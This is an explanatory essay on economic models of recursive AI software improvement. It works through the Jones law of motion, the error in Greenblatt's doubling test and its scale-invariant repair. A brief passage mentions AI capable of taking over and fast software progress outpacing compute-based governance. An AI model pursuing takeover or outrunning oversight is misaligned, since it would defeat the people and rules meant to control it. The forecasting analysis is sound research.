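# Scale-invariant conditions for software-driven growth in models of AI progress

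## What does it mean for AI software to double?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes broadly from more computing power, or compute, and better software. Developers get more compute by spending more on chips or by buying better ones, while better software lets the same chips do more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, defines software as basically everything other than the hardware, including the architecture of a neural network, the algorithm that trains it, the methods for getting good data, and the prompts and tools that developers wrap around a finished model. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI, came mostly from more compute. Teaching people to prompt a model to "think step by step" was a software improvement that cost almost nothing.

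Improving AI software takes research, which uses both labour and compute. The labour goes into coming up with ideas, writing code and interpreting results, and the compute is used to run experiments. Models of AI progress usually combine research labour (L) and research compute (C) into a single quantity, research input (E). Research raises the software level (A), which is the amount of useful AI work that a fixed amount of hardware yields.

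### Twice as many copies on the same chips

The easiest way to define a doubling of AI software is to count how many copies of a system the same hardware can run. If a data centre can run 1,000 copies of an AI system at once, and researchers find a way to run that system with half the computation, the data centre can then run 2,000 copies. The software level has doubled because the same chips now run twice as many copies, each as fast and capable as before.

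Real improvements are messier, because better software also lets AI systems do things that no number of older copies could do. Eth and Davidson handle this by convention: a gain in capability counts as a doubling if it raises the AI's total cognitive output by as much as a doubling of efficiency would. (Whether anyone can measure that is a separate problem, as is the choice between this and other measures of software.)

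If the copies are themselves AI researchers, doubling the software also doubles the workforce that improves it. Human researchers do not create this feedback loop, because a better algorithm does not produce more humans. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make the same point about whole economies in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They describe AI workers as an "accumulable" form of labour, one that people can increase by reinvesting what the economy produces.

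A weak version of the loop already exists, because researchers use AI to write code and run experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that signs of AI speeding up AI research have emerged over the past year. Most of the simple models describe the full version of the loop, in which AI does all the research.

A **software intelligence explosion** is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress driven by software alone, with hardware and human labour fixed. Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen call much the same thing a "software-only singularity". Eth and Davidson hold hardware fixed to isolate the effect of software, though they expect that companies would keep adding chips.

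A loop doesn't guarantee an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the loop can weaken if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if some other input runs short. They disagree with I. J. Good, the mathematician who introduced the idea of such an explosion in 1965 and thought a machine that could design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off.

### Slower, equal or faster doublings

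Eth and Davidson illustrate software doubling with a toy model. It starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, where each paper stands for a unit of progress. The first doubling takes two papers, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers, which together write two papers a month. How long the next doubling takes depends on how many papers it needs.

| Papers needed for each doubling | Time each doubling takes | Kind of growth |
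| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, then 6, then 18 | 2 months, then 3, then 4.5 | slower than exponential |
| 2, then 4, then 8 | 2 months every time | exponential |
| 2, then 3, then 4.5 | 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1 | faster than exponential |

Research gets harder in every row, but the rows differ in whether the difficulty grows faster than the workforce. In the top row, the number of papers required triples each time while the number of researchers only doubles, so progress slows down. In the bottom row, the number of papers required rises by only half each time while the number of researchers doubles, so progress speeds up.

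Growth is exponential when each doubling takes the same amount of time, or equivalently, when the percentage growth rate is constant. In ordinary speech the word tends to mean "very fast", but a quantity that doubles every century also grows exponentially. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's terms for the other two cases, "fizzle" when progress decelerates and "foom" when it accelerates.

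Software progress can be fast even when it fizzles, with each doubling taking longer than the last. In one of Eth and Davidson's illustrations, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the last, so the doublings take roughly 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings improve the software about thirtyfold in under a year. If each doubling instead takes 63% as long as the last, the doublings take about 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and so on, and the total stays below three months no matter how many doublings follow.

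That last feature means infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which looks absurd. The bottom row of the table has it too, since its doubling times add up to eight months. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects this literally to happen. The sensible reading is that the curve might fit well over some range, perhaps a very large one, until a physical limit or some neglected obstacle slows growth. Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. In that case the doubling times keep getting shorter, but not fast enough for their sum to be finite. The definition of a software intelligence explosion requires only that growth accelerate, which is a weaker claim than that it become infinite by a certain date.

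### Elasticities and logarithms

To turn a toy model into one they can estimate, economists describe each link in the loop by an elasticity. This is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed.

Suppose a laboratory's pace of progress has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to its number of researchers. Hiring 1% more researchers then raises the pace by about 0.5%. If the elasticity stays at 0.5 however large the laboratory gets, the pace is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, so quadrupling the number of researchers doubles the pace.

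Logarithms are convenient here because they turn multiplication into addition. A base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so an eightfold increase is three doublings and a threefold increase is about 1.58. In base 10, the logarithm of a hundredfold increase in researchers is 2, and the logarithm of the resulting tenfold increase in pace is 1. Dividing the second by the first gives the elasticity, 1/2. The fourfold hiring round gives the same answer (0.30 divided by 0.60). On logarithmic axes, the relationship is a straight line whose slope is the elasticity.

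The "if" in that example matters because an elasticity is a local quantity. A laboratory that gains from 1% more staff might gain nothing from a hundredfold increase because its chips are already busy. Cunningham and colleagues therefore allow their elasticities to vary, while the simpler models hold them constant.

### The law of motion

The equation at the centre of this literature relates the growth rate of software to the research input and to the level that software has already reached:

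growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

The growth rate is the proportional improvement per year, (1/A)(dA/dt). The constant θ sets the overall pace. The two exponents are elasticities, and most disagreements about software intelligence explosions are in some way about their sizes.

The equation comes from *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, in which the economist Charles Jones (1995) revised a theory of how research makes whole countries richer. In Paul Romer's model, which Jones started from, more researchers meant permanently faster growth, but this didn't match the record of the industrialised countries. Jones weakened the link, so that the long-run growth rate depended on things like the growth of the population and no longer on its size. Romer's model is the special case of Jones's equation in which λ is 1 and β is 0. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*,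 call the equation "the Jones law of motion" and note that economists have since applied it to single technologies, including computing hardware, agriculture and medicine.

**The parallel-effort exponent, λ,** is the elasticity of the rate of software progress with respect to research input. It is usually below 1 because teams working at the same time may pursue the same idea or have to wait for each other's results. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The laboratory in the example above has a λ of 0.5 if researchers are its only input. Erdil and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to parallel research.

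The **difficulty exponent, β,** describes how fast the growth rate falls as the software level rises, with research input held constant. If β is 1, each doubling of the software level halves the growth rate. If β is 0.5, each doubling cuts it by about 29%. If β is 0, the growth rate doesn't fall, so constant research input gives exponential growth forever.

β is often explained as ideas getting harder to find. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares research to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. His equation gives the amount of new knowledge per year, while the growth-rate form above gives the percentage increase, and his exponent on the stock of knowledge equals 1 − β. The fishing pond describes the case where that exponent is negative, so β is above 1 and each researcher adds less in absolute terms than earlier researchers did.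 When β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help. Each researcher adds more than earlier ones did ("standing on shoulders", in Jones's phrase), but the additions don't keep up with the growing stock, so the percentage growth rate still falls. The literature on AI tends to say "harder to find" in both cases.

With a constant human workforce and any β above zero, software growth slows down year after year. Jones's economies escape this by training ever more researchers. An AI research workforce offers another escape, and Epoch AI writes it down in the barest form possible. If AI does all the research, then research input is the software level times a fixed stock of compute:

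E = c × A

The software level now enters the law of motion twice. Better software raises the growth rate through E^λ, because it means more research, and lowers it through A^(−β), because the easier improvements have already been made. In this simplest case, the balance between the two effects depends on the ratio of λ to β, called the returns to software research (r). Epoch AI concedes that the equation leaves out experiments. If experiments keep needing as much compute however good the software gets, the model overstates the case for an explosion.

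### The question about doubling

Forecasters want to know which of the three kinds of growth would follow once AI can do the research, partly because several years' progress might happen in one. For comparison, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* notes that OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and about another three to get to its reasoning model o3. Effective compute, which is the amount of hardware developers use multiplied by the efficiency of their software, has grown roughly tenfold a year, so three years of such progress would be a thousandfold increase.

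The other part has to do with chips, whose factories take time to build and are visible to outsiders. Many proposals for governing AI rely on this by tracking stocks of hardware or requiring safety tests for any system trained with more than a set amount of computation. Eth and Davidson argue that fast software progress would soon make such measures outdated, since the same chips would support far more dangerous systems than they did when the rules were written. Greenblatt and Mallen have a related worry and ask whether a developer could build AI capable of taking over without first using AI to raise the world's production of compute more than tenfold.

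Davidson asks how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the answer is more than one, progress speeds up once AI supplies the effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives an example with human researchers, in which the answer is two because software efficiency quadruples when their number doubles. Davidson counts all research to date, while E in the law of motion is the effort at a given moment, but the two descriptions agree if λ is 1, meaning that researchers don't become less productive when more of them work in parallel.

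Greenblatt asks whether the rate of algorithmic progress more than doubles, or less than doubles, when the rate at which AI labour gets done doubles. Here the "rate" of progress has to mean the amount of software added per year, and the extra labour has to come from software that has itself doubled, so that the greater difficulty of the next improvements is already included. If "rate" meant percentage growth, requiring it to more than double would be far too strict, since any rise in the percentage is already an acceleration. Greenblatt's shorter version avoids these problems by asking whether each doubling of the supply of AI labour takes more or less time than the one before.

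Both men ask about doublings because they are easy to picture. Nothing in the law of motion is specific to doubling, so a forecaster could just as well ask about triplings.

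## Why did one test pass for a doubling and fail for a tripling?

Greenblatt published an estimate that gives one answer for a doubling and the opposite answer for a tripling. He posted it in a comment under his essay with Mallen to explain why he put roughly 50% on a software-only singularity being feasible. By "feasible" he meant that software alone could deliver gains equivalent to more than a 500-fold increase in effective compute above the existing trend, or about five years of algorithmic progress. He has since corrected the estimate, but the mistake is easy to make and takes some algebra to see.

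Greenblatt drew on recent history. AI companies have been adding researchers and chips for years, and their software has been improving. If he could work out how much of the improvement came from the researchers, he could then ask what would happen if AI doubled the supply of research labour while the stock of chips stayed the same.

### The inputs

The calculation needs four numbers. One is the rate of software progress, measured as the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given level of frontier performance falls each year. Greenblatt estimated this factor at 3 to 4 and used 3.5. He would previously have said 3, but raised the figure after reasoning models and DeepSeek v3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were released.

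He used a growth rate of 4-fold a year for compute, which includes both higher spending and better chips. This is his best guess for how fast companies' training compute has grown, and he assumed that their research compute had grown at the same rate.

For labour, Greenblatt started with the number of people working on the capabilities of language models, which had roughly tripled each year. He thought their average quality had fallen, so he counted this as a doubling. Doubling the number of people working in parallel also achieves less than doubling the speed at which they work. To allow for this, he raised 2 to the power 0.7, which gives about 1.6. The growth in labour was therefore equivalent to the same staff working 1.6 times faster each year. The exponent of 0.7 adjusts labour in the same way that λ adjusts research input as a whole.

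The last number is the compute weight (p), the elasticity of research input with respect to compute. Greenblatt guessed, partly from some poll questions, that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times slower once they had adapted. The base-10 logarithm of 2.5 is 0.4, so p is 0.4 and labour gets the remaining 0.6. Research input is then

E = C^0.4 × L^0.6

Research input is a Cobb–Douglas function of compute and labour. Doubling both doubles research input, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by 2^0.6, or about 1.52.

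Later figures for compute growth are close to Greenblatt's. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and investment in hardware about 2.5-fold, for a combined growth in compute of about 3.75-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5-fold a year.

Estimates for software are much less settled. The same report cites a range of roughly 2-fold to 6-fold a year for algorithmic efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about 6-fold, or about 9-fold for only the models at the frontier of algorithmic quality, with estimates for those models running from 3-fold to 40-fold. Greenblatt's 3.5 is therefore towards the low end of the published range.

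### A constant to make the year add up

Greenblatt put the yearly growth factors into a single equation:

3.5 = α × 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6

The left side is the growth of software. He asked about the amount of software added per year, but under steady exponential growth that amount also rises 3.5-fold each year, so the same number applies to both.

On the right, the growth in compute contributes a factor of 1.74 and the growth in labour a factor of 1.33. Together they make 2.31, which falls short of 3.5. The constant α makes up the difference:

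α = 3.5 / (4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6) = 1.52

Greenblatt then imagined that compute stops growing and labour doubles. The compute term becomes 1, and the equation gives

1.52 × 2^0.6 = 2.30

Doubling labour therefore seemed to multiply software progress by 2.3. Since 2.3 is more than 2, each round of improvement would be more than enough to drive the next, and Greenblatt concluded that the best-guess numbers pointed towards a software-only singularity.

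He warned that the result was very sensitive to the inputs. He reported that if researchers with a tenth of the compute worked 3 times slower instead of 2.5 times, the 2.3 would drop to 1.56, well short of the 2 needed to pass. That figure doesn't follow from his formula. A slowdown of 3 gives a compute weight of 0.48 and an α of 1.41, so doubling labour multiplies progress by about 2.03, which barely passes.

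But he was right that the verdict was fragile. If software growth is 3-fold a year, the bottom of his range, the result falls to 1.97, a narrow failure. At 4-fold, the top of the range, it is 2.63.

### Twofold passes, threefold fails

In a reply on the forum LessWrong, a user called deep pointed out the flaw. *All of deep's Comments + Replies* includes the reply and Greenblatt's answers. The user cautioned that they were not an expert, had not read Epoch AI's paper on the subject closely, and had worked through the problem with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but they thought the mathematics was right.

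The objection is that nothing in the problem singles out the number 2. What matters is whether scaling software up by some factor n raises the output of research by at least n. With n in place of 2, Greenblatt's condition becomes

α × n^(1 − p) > n

Dividing both sides by n^(1 − p) leaves

α > n^p

The left side of the condition is fixed at 1.52, but the right side grows with n, so whether the condition holds depends on which n the forecaster picks.

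| Labour multiplied by (n) | Progress multiplied by (α × n^0.6) | Value α must exceed (n^0.4) | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.52 | 1.00 | pass |
| 2 | 2.30 | 1.32 | pass |
| 2.83 | 2.83 | 1.52 | exactly level |
| 3 | 2.93 | 1.55 | fail |
| 10 | 6.04 | 2.51 | fail |

The test's result changes from pass to fail at n = α^(1/p) = 2.83. Forecasters using the same data and formula would therefore expect an explosion if they asked about doublings and a fizzle if they asked about triplings.

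The test is inconsistent even if we use it only for doublings, because a quadrupling is two doublings in a row. If each doubling of labour multiplies progress by 2.30, two of them multiply it by 5.28, which is more than 4. But putting n = 4 straight into the formula gives 3.48, which is less than 4. The same quadrupling therefore passes or fails depending on whether the forecaster takes it in one step or two.

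In the top row of the table, the multiplier is 1, so labour doesn't change. Compute is also fixed, so progress should be multiplied by 1, but the formula gives 1.52. The formula can't give 1 when nothing has changed, because it always includes α.

A constant is normal in a formula for a laboratory's research output, where it converts researchers and chips into units of output. But it cancels when a forecaster divides this year's output by last year's. Greenblatt's equation already dealt in multiples, so it should have had no constant. With the inputs used, its constant, α, happens to be about 1.52, as is 2^0.6, so half of the apparent effect of doubling labour, measured in logarithms, is present even when no labour is added.

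In a real laboratory, a shortage of free chips could make a large increase in labour less effective than a small one, but Greenblatt's formula has no such bottleneck. Its exponents stay at 0.4 and 0.6 however large the increase, and nothing changes for researchers or chips at 2.83.

Better data would move the switch but not remove it. If software improves 6-fold a year and compute grows 5-fold, in line with the more recent figures, and Greenblatt's other inputs stay the same, α is 2.38 and the switch moves to about 8.7. A tripling then passes and a tenfold increase fails. If software improves only 2-fold a year, α drops to 0.79 and every increase fails. Whenever α is above 1, a small enough increase will pass and a large enough one will fail.

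### The same history, read every six months

The time period is as arbitrary a choice as n. Greenblatt's growth factors are all for one year, but he could have used any other period, since the trends he assumed are smooth. Growth of 3.5-fold a year is the same trend as growth of 1.87-fold every six months, or 12.25-fold every two years. A test of whether software progress accelerates shouldn't depend on which period is used.

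The original test depends on the length of time over which growth is measured. As deep pointed out, this is because α divides a year's software growth by a year's growth in research input. Over half a year, both amounts are smaller, and α comes out closer to 1.

| Period | Software | Compute | Labour | α | Effect of doubling labour | Verdict switches at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
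| Half a year | 1.87× | 2× | 1.26× | 1.23 | 1.87× (fail) | n = 1.68 |
| One year | 3.5× | 4× | 1.6× | 1.52 | 2.30× (pass) | n = 2.83 |
| Two years | 12.25× | 16× | 2.56× | 2.30 | 3.48× (pass) | n = 8.0 |

Every row describes the same history. The test for a doubling fails on half-yearly figures and passes on yearly ones, with the change at a period of about eight months. The test for a tripling fails on yearly figures but would pass on figures that each cover thirteen months.

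The figures in the last column all put the switch at the same pace of growth. Growing 1.68-fold every six months is the same as growing 2.83-fold every year or 8.0-fold every two years. The figures are larger for longer periods because more growth accumulates at that pace. The test passed for a doubling and failed for a tripling because the switch is at 2.83-fold growth, which lies between them.

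deep suggested that a one-year α will probably give reasonable-looking results when the forecaster compares it with growth likely to happen in about a year, such as one doubling. Greenblatt's choices matched in this way, which would explain why his answer looked sensible. If he had combined yearly data with a thousandfold or a 1% increase in labour, the mismatch would have been obvious much sooner.

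### Subtracting where the test should divide

The error is easiest to see in doublings. Growth of 3.5-fold a year is 1.81 doublings of software a year. Research input grew 2.31-fold, or 1.21 doublings a year. Dividing one growth factor by the other, as Greenblatt did to find α, means subtracting one of these numbers from the other:

1.81 − 1.21 = 0.60 doublings a year

In the same terms, the condition α > n^p requires this difference to exceed 0.4 times the number of doublings in n. For a doubling, the threshold is 0.40, so a difference of 0.60 passes. A tripling is 1.58 doublings, which raises the threshold to 0.63, so the same difference fails.

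But 0.60 is a number of doublings *per year*, while 0.40 and 0.63 are numbers of doublings. Comparing them is like comparing a speed with a distance, which requires choosing a length of time. Greenblatt used yearly data and so implicitly chose one year.

The test should use the ratio of the two growth rates. Dividing 1.81 by 1.21 gives about 1.5, and "per year" cancels. Measured per half-year, the rates would be 0.90 and 0.60, and their ratio would still be about 1.5. Counting in triplings instead of doublings would shrink both rates by the same proportion and leave the ratio unchanged. In place of α, deep used a ratio like this, with an allowance for the fixed stock of chips. On Greenblatt's inputs, it falls slightly on the other side of the threshold.

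The same diagnosis follows from elasticities, which are slopes on logarithmic axes. According to Cunningham and colleagues, software accelerates by itself when the total elasticity of new improvements with respect to the existing software level is greater than 1, with outside inputs held fixed. The total must count every way better software affects research, including the growing difficulty of the next improvement. Because an elasticity measures the response to a very small change, its definition doesn't depend on a multiplier such as doubling or tripling.

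Greenblatt's formula is a straight line on such axes, with a slope of 0.6. The constant α raises the whole line without making it steeper. The line starts above the break-even line (on which progress rises exactly as much as labour) but is less steep, so the two must cross, and they do so at 2.83. His test checked whether the line was high enough at one chosen point.

Deleting α would make the test consistent but would not repair it. Because n^0.6 is less than n for every n above 1, a doubling, a tripling and a tenfold increase would all fail. But they would fail whatever the record of software progress, because the slope of 0.6 comes entirely from the guess about how researchers would cope with a tenth of the compute. Even if software had improved a hundredfold a year with the same staff and chips, the test would still predict a fizzle. The record should affect the result, since it is evidence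 of how much software improves for a given increase in research input.

A test can still use doublings. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks a version of Davidson's question about cumulative research effort, with doublings of automated research labour in place of doublings of software. The forecaster divides the number of doublings of labour by the number of doublings of effort. An answer of 1.5 means that a doubling of effort brings 1.5 doublings of labour, and also that a tripling of effort brings 1.5 triplings of labour.

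Tadepalli gives another reason to prefer ratios. The level of technology "has no natural units", so data can determine its individual elasticities only up to a common scale. If one researcher measures software by a quantity that doubles whenever another researcher's quantity quadruples, they will disagree about β and about how strongly better software raises the supply of research labour, but they will agree about the returns, because the returns are one elasticity divided by another and the common scale cancels.

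### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt first replied that he thought he had made an error and was making sure he understood it. In a longer answer to deep, he agreed that the objection to α and to the model behind it was correct, apologised, and said he had been confusing a few things when he wrote the estimate. He also edited his original comment to send readers to the new derivation, and moved the old working into a footnote that marks it as mistaken.

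Greenblatt thought the replacement was correct and had tried to check it, but he wasn't confident in his check. He also noticed that it left something out. The figure of 3.5 measures how much less compute it takes to reach a given level of performance, whereas the feedback loop depends on how much research labour the same chips can supply. He had originally treated the two as nearly interchangeable, but no longer did by the time he replied.

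## Which test gives the same answer for every multiplier?

The law of motion already contains a test that doesn't depend on the multiplier, and it takes only a few lines to derive. In the simplest case AI does all the research, so research input is a fixed multiple of the software level (E = c × A). Putting this into the law gives

growth rate of A = θ × (c × A)^λ × A^(−β) = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

θ and c are constants, so only the exponent λ − β matters. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, the growth rate stays the same, which is exponential growth. Dividing both sides of λ > β by β gives the condition in its usual form:

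r = λ / β > 1

(This assumes that β is above zero. If it weren't, improvements wouldn't be getting harder in percentage terms, and any positive λ would produce acceleration.)

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) reach the same condition using the amount of software added per year instead of the percentage. That amount is the growth rate times A, so it varies as A^(1+λ−β), and growth is faster than exponential when this exponent exceeds 1. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives λ > β again. Using wording from Erdil and colleagues, they define "foom" as a proportional improvement in software that leads to a greater-than-proportional improvement in the research that AI then produces. This definition is roughly Greenblatt's question without the number 2.

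### Why the number cancels

Suppose a laboratory's research input, E, rises n-fold and then stays there. Software grows faster for a while, but the remaining improvements get harder to find, and growth eventually slows to its old rate. That happens when E^λ × A^(−β) returns to its old value. E^λ has risen by a factor of n^λ, so A^β must have risen by the same factor. The software level, A, has therefore risen by a factor of n^(λ/β), or n^r.

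When software supplies the research, an n-fold improvement in software provides n times the research input. That input is enough to keep growth above its old rate until software is n^r times better. Software is only n times better at this point, so it is growing faster than before if n^r is larger than n, and more slowly if n^r is smaller. The table gives n^r for a few cases.

| Research input multiplied by (n) | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
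| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.015 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 3 | 5.20 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 10 | 31.6 |

Every entry is smaller than n when r is 0.5 and larger than n when r is 1.5. The same pattern holds for every n above 1. Taking logarithms of n^r > n gives r × log n > log n, and dividing both sides by log n, which is positive, leaves r > 1.

The formula also passes the two checks that Greenblatt's failed. Two doublings give 2^r × 2^r = 4^r, the same as one quadrupling, and setting n = 1 gives 1.

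A power law is the only kind of relationship that responds the same way at every scale. Suppose that multiplying an input by n always multiplies the output by the same factor, h(n), whatever the input's starting value. Multiplying by n and then by m is the same as multiplying by nm, so h(nm) = h(n) × h(m). If doubling the input multiplies the output by 2^k, then quadrupling the input must multiply the output by 4^k, and multiplying the input by the square root of 2 must multiply the output by 2^(k/2). As long as the response has no jumps, the same pattern holds for every n, so h(n) = n^k.

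If progress were proportional to the base-10 logarithm of the number of researchers, the effect of multiplying researchers by ten would depend on the starting number. Going from 10 to 100 researchers would double progress (from 1 to 2), but going from 100 to 1,000 would raise it by only 50% (from 2 to 3).

The test is scale-invariant because economists chose to write the law of motion as a power law, not because of any fact about AI laboratories. Erdil and colleagues consider that choice reasonable for a measure of progress if exponentially growing research input should eventually make the measure grow exponentially. They suggest using this rule to decide whether A should stand for a measured quantity, its logarithm or its exponential. A forecaster who picks the wrong one can still calculate an r, but it won't stay constant.

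An older argument by the writer Ramez Naam gives the same answer for every multiplier n. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on gwern.net, quotes and criticises it. Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only √2, or 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% of the AI's own intelligence. If we replace Naam's doubling with a multiplier of three, the successor is 1.73 times as intelligent as the team, or 58% of the AI's own level. With a multiplier of ten, it is 3.16 times as intelligent, or 32%. The successor is always less intelligent than the AI that designs it because the exponent is one half, which is below 1.

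The essay objects that an AI can't be stuck designing stupider successors, since it could make an equally intelligent one by copying itself. It also objects that Naam never makes clear what the inputs and outputs are. Both objections seem fair, and they concern whether one half is the right exponent for anything real.

Naam also endorsed a reader's charts in which nearly every kind of rising difficulty made intelligence level off. An exponent of one half doesn't imply that, at least in the law of motion. If reaching level A takes total effort proportional to A², then β is 2, λ is 1 and r is 0.5. The amount of software added per year varies as A^(1+1−2), which is constant, so software keeps improving by the same amount every year, with no ceiling. This is still a fizzle, because its percentage growth keeps falling.

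### Measuring r from steady growth

Estimating λ and β separately is hard. Their ratio is easier, because steady growth reveals it. If software has grown at a constant rate, E^λ × A^(−β) must have been constant too. Research input was rising and pushing this product up, while the software level was rising and pushing it down, and the two must have balanced:

λ × growth rate of E = β × growth rate of A

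Rearranging gives

r = λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

This is why dividing one rate of doubling by the other, as deep did, was the right repair. On Greenblatt's figures r is about 1.5, whatever period the forecaster chooses. (In natural logarithms, which the formulas below use, software grew at a rate of 1.25 a year and research input at 0.84.)

The balance requires steady growth, and Erdil and colleagues class this ratio as the "naive" method, good for rough estimates. If research input starts growing at a new rate, software growth takes time to settle. The law of motion implies that, near the steady rate, the gap between software growth and that rate closes at a yearly rate of λ times the growth rate of research input. With a λ of 0.6 and input growth of 0.84, half the gap closes in about 1.4 years, so a few years of steady input growth should be enough for software growth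 to settle.

An error in the steadiness assumption matters more than one might expect. When software growth is itself speeding up, the exact relationship is

r = (growth rate of A / growth rate of E) + (rate at which A's growth rate rises) / (β × growth rate of E)

If β is 0.4 and the growth rate of software has been rising by 10% a year (for example, from 1.25 to about 1.38), the extra term is about 0.28, and r is about 1.8 instead of the 1.5 given by the simple ratio. If software growth has been slowing, the simple ratio overstates r.

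We also can't work out λ and β individually from steady growth. An r of 1.5 is compatible with a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4, or with 0.3 and 0.2. Modellers usually choose λ on other grounds and then calculate β. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, takes a λ of 0.4 and an r of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues, and divides λ by r to get a β of 0.32. It does so because the most reliable evidence is usually about the ratio r.

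#### Two ways to double the total

Davidson's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* frames the question in terms of a doubling of cumulative research input. A laboratory can double this input by doing twice as much research over the same period or by keeping its research at the same level for twice as long, and these two cases give different answers.

Tadepalli integrates the law of motion and finds that A^β rises in step with accumulated research, where the research at each moment counts as E^λ to allow for duplicated work. If E has been constant for T years, and the starting level of software was low enough to ignore, then

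A is proportional to (E^λ × T)^(1/β)

Doubling E therefore gives λ/β doublings of software, while doubling T gives 1/β. Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4, and research input consists only of people. A laboratory with 100 researchers accumulates 1,000 researcher-years in a decade. If it had employed 200 researchers over that decade, its software would have ended up 2.8 times as good (1.5 doublings). If the original 100 instead work a second decade, their software ends up 5.7 times as good as it was after the first (2.5 doublings). Both options total 2,000 researcher-years, but the first yields less because 200 people working at once get in each other's way more than 100 do.

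For a software intelligence explosion, the relevant number is λ/β, because better software increases how much research gets done at a given moment, not how much time is available for research. Using 1/β instead would make an explosion look more likely whenever λ is below 1.

The ambiguity has probably done little harm in practice. Under long-running exponential growth, total research to date and the current rate of research double together. Davidson and his co-author estimate their figure from how many times software doubled for each doubling of the researcher population, and such data measure λ/β.

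### Keeping the chips fixed

So far research input has risen in proportion to software, as if automated researchers needed nothing but themselves. With compute as a separate input, E = C^p × L^(1−p). If AI supplies the labour in proportion to its software level and the stock of chips stays the same, then E varies only as A^(1−p). The growth rate of software now varies as A^(λ(1−p)−β), and it rises when

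r × (1 − p) > 1

deep named this quantity the takeoff ratio. It is scale-invariant for the same reason as before, since r(1 − p) simply takes the place of r in the exponent.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the condition as a sum, φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. Their φ is 1 − β and their γ is the compute weight, p. Substituting these gives (1 − p)λ > β, which is the same condition. They derive it for the case in which compute and labour combine in the Cobb–Douglas way, with weights that stay the same however lopsided the mix becomes. (Bottlenecks that grow as labour outruns compute need a different formula.)

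On Greenblatt's inputs, r is 1.5 and 1 − p is 0.6, so the takeoff ratio is 0.9, a little short of the threshold of 1. Doubling software supplies enough research to sustain the old growth rate only up to 1.87 times the original software level, and a tenfold improvement only up to 7.9 times. If software improves 4-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, r is 1.66 and the takeoff ratio is 0.99, almost at the threshold.

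The takeoff ratio can also be written without r:

takeoff ratio = growth rate of A / (growth rate of L + p/(1 − p) × growth rate of C)

The denominator is how fast labour alone would have had to grow, with chips held constant, to increase research input as much as labour and chips did together. On Greenblatt's figures, this is about 4.03-fold a year, so the field got its 3.5-fold yearly improvement in software from the equivalent of a 4.03-fold yearly increase in labour. Once AI is the workforce, a 3.5-fold improvement in software yields only 3.5 times the labour, which is less than it took to produce that improvement. Software growth of 4-fold a year nearly breaks even because 4 is just below 4.03.

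The takeoff ratio is sensitive to the compute weight. If researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 3 times slower, rather than the 2.5 times Greenblatt guessed, the ratio drops to 0.72. If they would work only 2.3 times slower, it is 1. Nobody knows the slowdown well enough to tell 2.3 from 2.5. The repaired test gives the same answer for every multiplier, but on these inputs it isn't much more decisive than the original.

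Dividing software growth by labour growth and ignoring compute is the wrong way to avoid the problem, because it counts everything the extra chips made possible as the researchers' contribution. With the same inputs, it gives 2.7, three times the takeoff ratio. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts from a ratio of software growth to researcher growth and lowers it from 4 to 3 to correct for this, along with making several other adjustments in both directions.

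#### Counting labour as the square of software

All of this assumes that doubling the software level doubles the research labour on the same chips. The conversion exponent (η) relaxes the assumption by making labour proportional to A^η. The growth rate then varies as A^(λ(1−p)η−β), and the full condition is

takeoff ratio = r × (1 − p) × η > 1

By the time he replied to deep, Greenblatt thought research labour grew roughly as the square of algorithmic efficiency, because of a comment by Davidson about how efficiency gains affect capability. That makes η equal to 2 and the takeoff ratio 1.8, well above the threshold. A 3.5-fold improvement in software then provides about 12 times the labour, compared with the 4.03 times required. No other plausible change to Greenblatt's inputs changes the result as much.

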